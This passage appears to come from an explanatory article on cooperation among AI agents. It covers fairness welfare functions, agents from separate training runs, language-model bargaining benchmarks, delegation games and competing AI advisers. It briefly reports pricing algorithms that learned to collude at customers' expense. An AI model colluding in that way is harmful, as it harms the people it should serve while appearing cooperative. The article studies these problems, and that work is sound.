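| Town 1 shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Town 1 keeps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If each AI counts only its own town, keeping is better for that town whatever the other AI does, so both AIs keep and everyone gets 1 instead of 3. Curvature makes no difference, because any increasing function ranks 5 above 3 and 1 above 0.

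If both AIs count both towns, an AI that maximizes the plain sum or the sum of square roots always shares. Maximin is more averse to inequality, which makes cooperation harder here. A maximin AI shares only if it expects the other to share, since sharing alone would leave its own town at 0. Two maximin AIs could therefore both keep their ambulances, and neither could improve the outcome by changing alone.

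### Two curvatures

AIs that count the same people can still disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with another game between two AIs. If both AIs choose B, the first person gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each person gets 2. If they choose differently, both people get nothing.

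| Rule | B (4 and 1) | S (2 and 2) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 4 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 3 | 2.83 | B |
| Sum of logarithms | 1.39 | 1.39 | tie |
| Sum of −1/utility | −1.25 | −1 | S |
| Maximin | 1 | 2 | S |

In the family u^ρ/ρ, an AI with any positive ρ prefers B and an AI with any negative ρ prefers S, so even two AIs with very similar curvatures can disagree. The plans have equal Nash welfare, but an AI that applies Nash welfare to expected utilities prefers to choose between them with a shared coin flip. The two people's expected utilities are then 3 and 1.5, which raises the product from 4 to 4.5.

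If an AI that adds square roots chooses B and an AI that adds −1/utility chooses S, both people get nothing, which is the worst outcome under both rules. Each AI would switch if it knew the other's choice, but they mismatch if each expects the other to give way or if both give way at once.

Agreeing to treat people alike still rules out some self-serving demands. For example, the second person would prefer a plan that gives the two people 1 and 11 over one that gives them 15 and 10, but the second plan ranks higher under every rule in the table.

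### Agents from separate training runs

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem on small agents that learned by trial and error in four games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated B and S game, and two games in which agents collect coins on a grid. In the standard coin game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour, so the obvious way to cooperate is to leave each other's coins alone. In the new version, the agents can pick up some coins only together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. A more equal arrangement lets the agent that benefits less sometimes take a coin for itself.

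The agents learned through two kinds of algorithm. In the first, each agent anticipates how the other will learn from its behaviour, and there is no explicit welfare function. The second learns a joint plan that maximizes a chosen welfare function, then punishes an agent that departs from the plan. The welfare function was either the plain sum or that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards. The penalized version favours more equal outcomes, as a concave sum does, though it isn't one.

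Agents paired from separate training runs typically still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the standard coin game. In the other two games, they did slightly worse if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't. Leaving out the welfare function didn't help, because in the B and S game separate runs settled on different efficient outcomes. In the new coin game, some agents mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

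More flexible agents did better. Each had a set of acceptable welfare functions and drew another from it at random when its partner seemed to follow a different one. On a scale from 0 for complete breakdown to 1 for the best result under either welfare function, the worst pairing of inflexible agents in the new coin game scored 0.12. Making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one. But when the two inflexible agents swapped welfare functions, they scored 0.92, so the harm from disagreement depended heavily on which agent held which function.

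Flexible agents are easier to exploit. In the B and S game, an AI that accepts either plan will end up with S if its partner accepts only S. So the second person would gain by sending an AI that insists on S, and the first person would gain by sending one that insists on B.

This problem is hard to avoid by designing the AIs differently. Suppose the first person's AI aims for B in a way that the second person can't exploit by sending a different AI. The second person then gets at most 1, their payoff from B. Likewise, if the second person's AI aims for S and the first person can't exploit it, the first person gets at most 2. When these two AIs meet, the two people's payoffs add up to at most 3, compared with 5 under B and 4 under S.

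The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards. In practice, people could gain by misreporting them.

### Language models that bargain

Unlike the agents in those experiments, language models can talk before they act, but they also do worse with unfamiliar partners. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) measured how often models chose actions that maximized total welfare in one-shot games. Their scores were 6 points lower on average when they faced other models than when they faced copies of themselves, and most of the drop was among the most cooperative models. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had pairs of models play a repeated game in which both wanted to choose the same option but each preferred a different one. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

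A developer can't assume that a partner AI will behave like its predecessor. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models had similar coordination scores, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per condition, and newer models have since replaced them.

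The best-designed bargaining test is a tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). Five frontier models played 15,000 negotiations, with every model facing every model as both buyer and seller. Each side had a private limit on the price it could accept. The models made binding offers through a separate channel from their messages, so the researchers could score every deal exactly.

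The most successful model opened with a price far above its cost and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded readily did worst as a buyer on both measures. Being accommodating therefore exposed an agent to exploitation and was associated with fewer agreements.

Negotiators can increase their combined gains by agreeing on terms other than price, which only divides those gains. If a longer lease is worth $600 to a landlord and costs the tenant $200, agreeing to it adds $400 to their combined gains, whatever the rent. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 tasks with terms like these. The models usually reached agreement but missed many worthwhile trades. The best model scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards high joint welfare, and scores generally fell as more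 buyers and sellers joined.

Training an agent to negotiate for one side may mostly shift gains to that side from the other. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), researchers trained models to act as sellers. With one learning rate, buyers lost 88% and 93% as much as sellers gained for the two largest models, and total welfare barely changed. With a learning rate three times as high, buyers lost 55% and 48% as much as sellers gained, and total welfare rose.

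These experiments gave agents payoffs or prices to pursue, so they don't show what happens when agents have different welfare functions. Language models may share a default welfare function. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models allocating resources strongly favor the plain sum, which often produces severe inequality. Two such models might both choose B in the earlier game, but persuasion easily changes their allocations.

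Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, came closer to testing a disagreement about fairness, though they did not pair two ethical frameworks with each other. They had two agents debate how to allocate hospital resources. One followed an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or prioritarianism, and the other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The first agent only partly moderated the second's bias.

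### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, offer a way to separate these problems. In their model, each person hands a decision to their own AI, and the AIs' choices together determine the outcome. They define four measures, each from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an AI's preferences with its stakeholder's after putting both on a standard scale. It is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
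- **Individual capability** is how close an AI comes to its best response to what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the AIs' preferences are to one another.
- **Collective capability** is how far the AIs, by working together, close the gap between their worst equilibrium and their best outcome.

Their main theorem limits the shortfall, which is the difference between the highest average utility the n people could have had and the average they get:

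shortfall ≤ (4K/n) × [m₁(1 − A₁) + … + mₙ(1 − Aₙ)] + r × [(W₀ − W₁) + (1 − C)(W* − W₀)] + R

The first part is the loss from misalignment. A₁ to Aₙ are the AIs' individual alignments, m₁ to mₙ measure how strong each person's preferences are, and K depends on how we measure differences in preferences. The second part is the loss from the AIs' mistakes and failure to work together. W* is the highest average utility the AIs could achieve by their own standards, W₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and W₁ is the worst-case average given the mistakes they do make. C is their collective capability, and r converts the AIs' utility scale into the people's.

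R accounts for calibration errors, which arise when different AIs' scales need different conversion rates. It can be zero if the rates are equal or the AIs' preferences are identical. A separate bound shows that as people's preferences become more alike, the best achievable average approaches the average they would get if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once.

No single measure is enough to ensure a good outcome. In the ambulance example, each AI can be perfectly aligned with its own town and choose its best response, yet both towns lose. Highly capable AIs whose preferences were the opposite of people's would seek the worst outcome for people. A well-aligned AI with no capability might take any action, good or bad. In some games, even small mistakes can reduce welfare from the best possible level to nearly the worst.

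AIs with very similar goals can fail to cooperate too. In the traveller's dilemma, two AIs, each acting for one person, name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both people get the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the person whose AI named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Both people mostly want high numbers, yet each gains if their AI names one less than the other. The only equilibrium gives them 2 each, although they could have had 100 each.

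Calibration matters because an AI can share its stakeholder's preferences exactly and still record them on a different scale. Suppose the second person's AI in the B and S game multiplies that person's utilities by three. The AIs' total is now 7 for B and 8 for S, so they choose S, even though the people's own utilities sum to more under B. Perfect capabilities and individual alignment guarantee a Pareto efficient outcome, but not the largest total of the people's own utilities. Developers who build AIs separately would need to agree on how to compare their stakeholders' utilities.

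In simulations of small random games, people's welfare rose with each of the four measures. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment fairly easily from observed outcomes. Capability was much harder to estimate, because observers may never see what the AIs could have achieved.

### More cooperation with less welfare

More cooperation does not always mean more welfare, because players may have to give up some of their own payoff to get others to cooperate. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) simulates 50 players who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. In each prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Some cooperators also give up 1 to punish defectors or, in another version, to reward other cooperators.

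If each punishment takes 3 from the defector, a punisher who meets a defector ends with −2 and the defector with −1, for a total of −3. When everyone defects, every pair's total is 0. If half the players are punishers, half are defectors, and they meet at random, a quarter of the pairs total 2, half total −3 and a quarter total 0, for an average of −1. Cooperation has risen from 0% to 50%, but total welfare has fallen. Total welfare is positive only when more than three quarters of the players are punishers.

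In the simulations, punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but reward usually produced more welfare. Making punishment more effective tended to reduce welfare. When an outside institution provided the incentives, welfare was sometimes highest with cooperation well below 100%. With one inefficient type of reward, for example, welfare peaked when about half the players cooperated.

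The advantage of rewards comes partly from the model's assumptions. A reward increases total welfare when the recipient gains more than the giver loses, while every punishment reduces it. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure welfare separately from cooperation.

Cooperation between AIs can also harm other people. Affonso cites work in which pricing algorithms learned to collude at customers' expense without anyone programming them to. A test that recorded only how often the algorithms cooperated would have counted this as a success.

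### Competing providers without a shared objective

AIs may also serve people well without cooperating or maximizing any shared welfare sum. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models self-interested companies that each offer an AI adviser. The companies first commit to how their advisers will behave. Each user then chooses an adviser, talks to it and makes a decision.

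Suppose two drug makers offer advisers to a patient who has one of two equally likely conditions, and each maker's drug treats a different condition. The patient gets 1 from the right drug and 0 from the wrong one. Each maker's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 2 if the patient takes its drug, so each would rather sell its drug even when it's the wrong one. But the patient always takes one of the two drugs, so the makers' biases cancel out and their average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 1.

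If neither adviser reveals anything and the patient always takes the first drug, the second maker's average payoff is 0.5. By offering honest advice, it would attract the patient and raise its payoff to 2.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a user is doing worse than they would with honest advice. Any provider could offer that advice and win the user. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by doing this, so honest advice wouldn't raise any weighted combination of the providers' payoffs. But one such combination matches the user's interests, so honest advice wouldn't help the user either, which contradicts the assumption.

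This argument requires two assumptions, which Collina and colleagues call Weak Market Alignment. First, each provider's payoff must be a sum of separate terms, one for each user's decision. Second, each user's utility must equal a weighted sum of the providers' terms for that user, with no negative weights, plus a constant. If both assumptions hold approximately, so does the guarantee. The second fails if the drug makers care only about sales, because their payoffs then don't depend on which illness the patient has.

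Providers must also be able to treat users differently. Suppose two firms want to know which of many markets to enter, and both will stay out if they learn nothing. The first provider gets ⅓ if the first firm enters the right market and ⅔ if the second firm stays out. The second provider's payoffs are the same with the firms swapped. If each provider must offer both firms the same adviser, it gets ⅓ by revealing the right market and ⅔ by keeping quiet, so neither reveals anything. If providers can personalize their advisers, each has reason to inform the firm it wants to succeed, and both firms learn the right market. Each provider then gets only ⅓, and the firms benefit because the providers fail to cooperate in keeping quiet.

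Without personalization, Collina and colleagues need a stronger condition. Each provider's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of users' utilities, and every user must have a positive weight with at least one provider. If providers can also reveal everything they know, every user does nearly as well as the benchmark. The guarantee here therefore depends on providers' payoffs being close to welfare sums, though providers can use different weights.

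New users can break this guarantee. In one example, a provider stops giving useful advice because it wants a new user to do nothing, and the original user's utility falls from 1 to ⅔. With personalization, existing users keep their guarantee when new users arrive.

Collina and colleagues tested the conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weak Market Alignment fitted better as they added models, but some groups remained harder to match than others. Errors for the stronger condition were about 30–40% larger. The study measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the worst case. The models also weren't competing for users.

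The guarantee is also limited to what the providers know in common, and it assumes that users can tell which adviser is best for them. It offers little to someone with only one provider, unless that provider's interests match their own. The model also assumes that each user's welfare depends only on their own decision, so it doesn't cover cases where people compete for the same ambulance or must live under the same policy. It therefore can't replace a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's.
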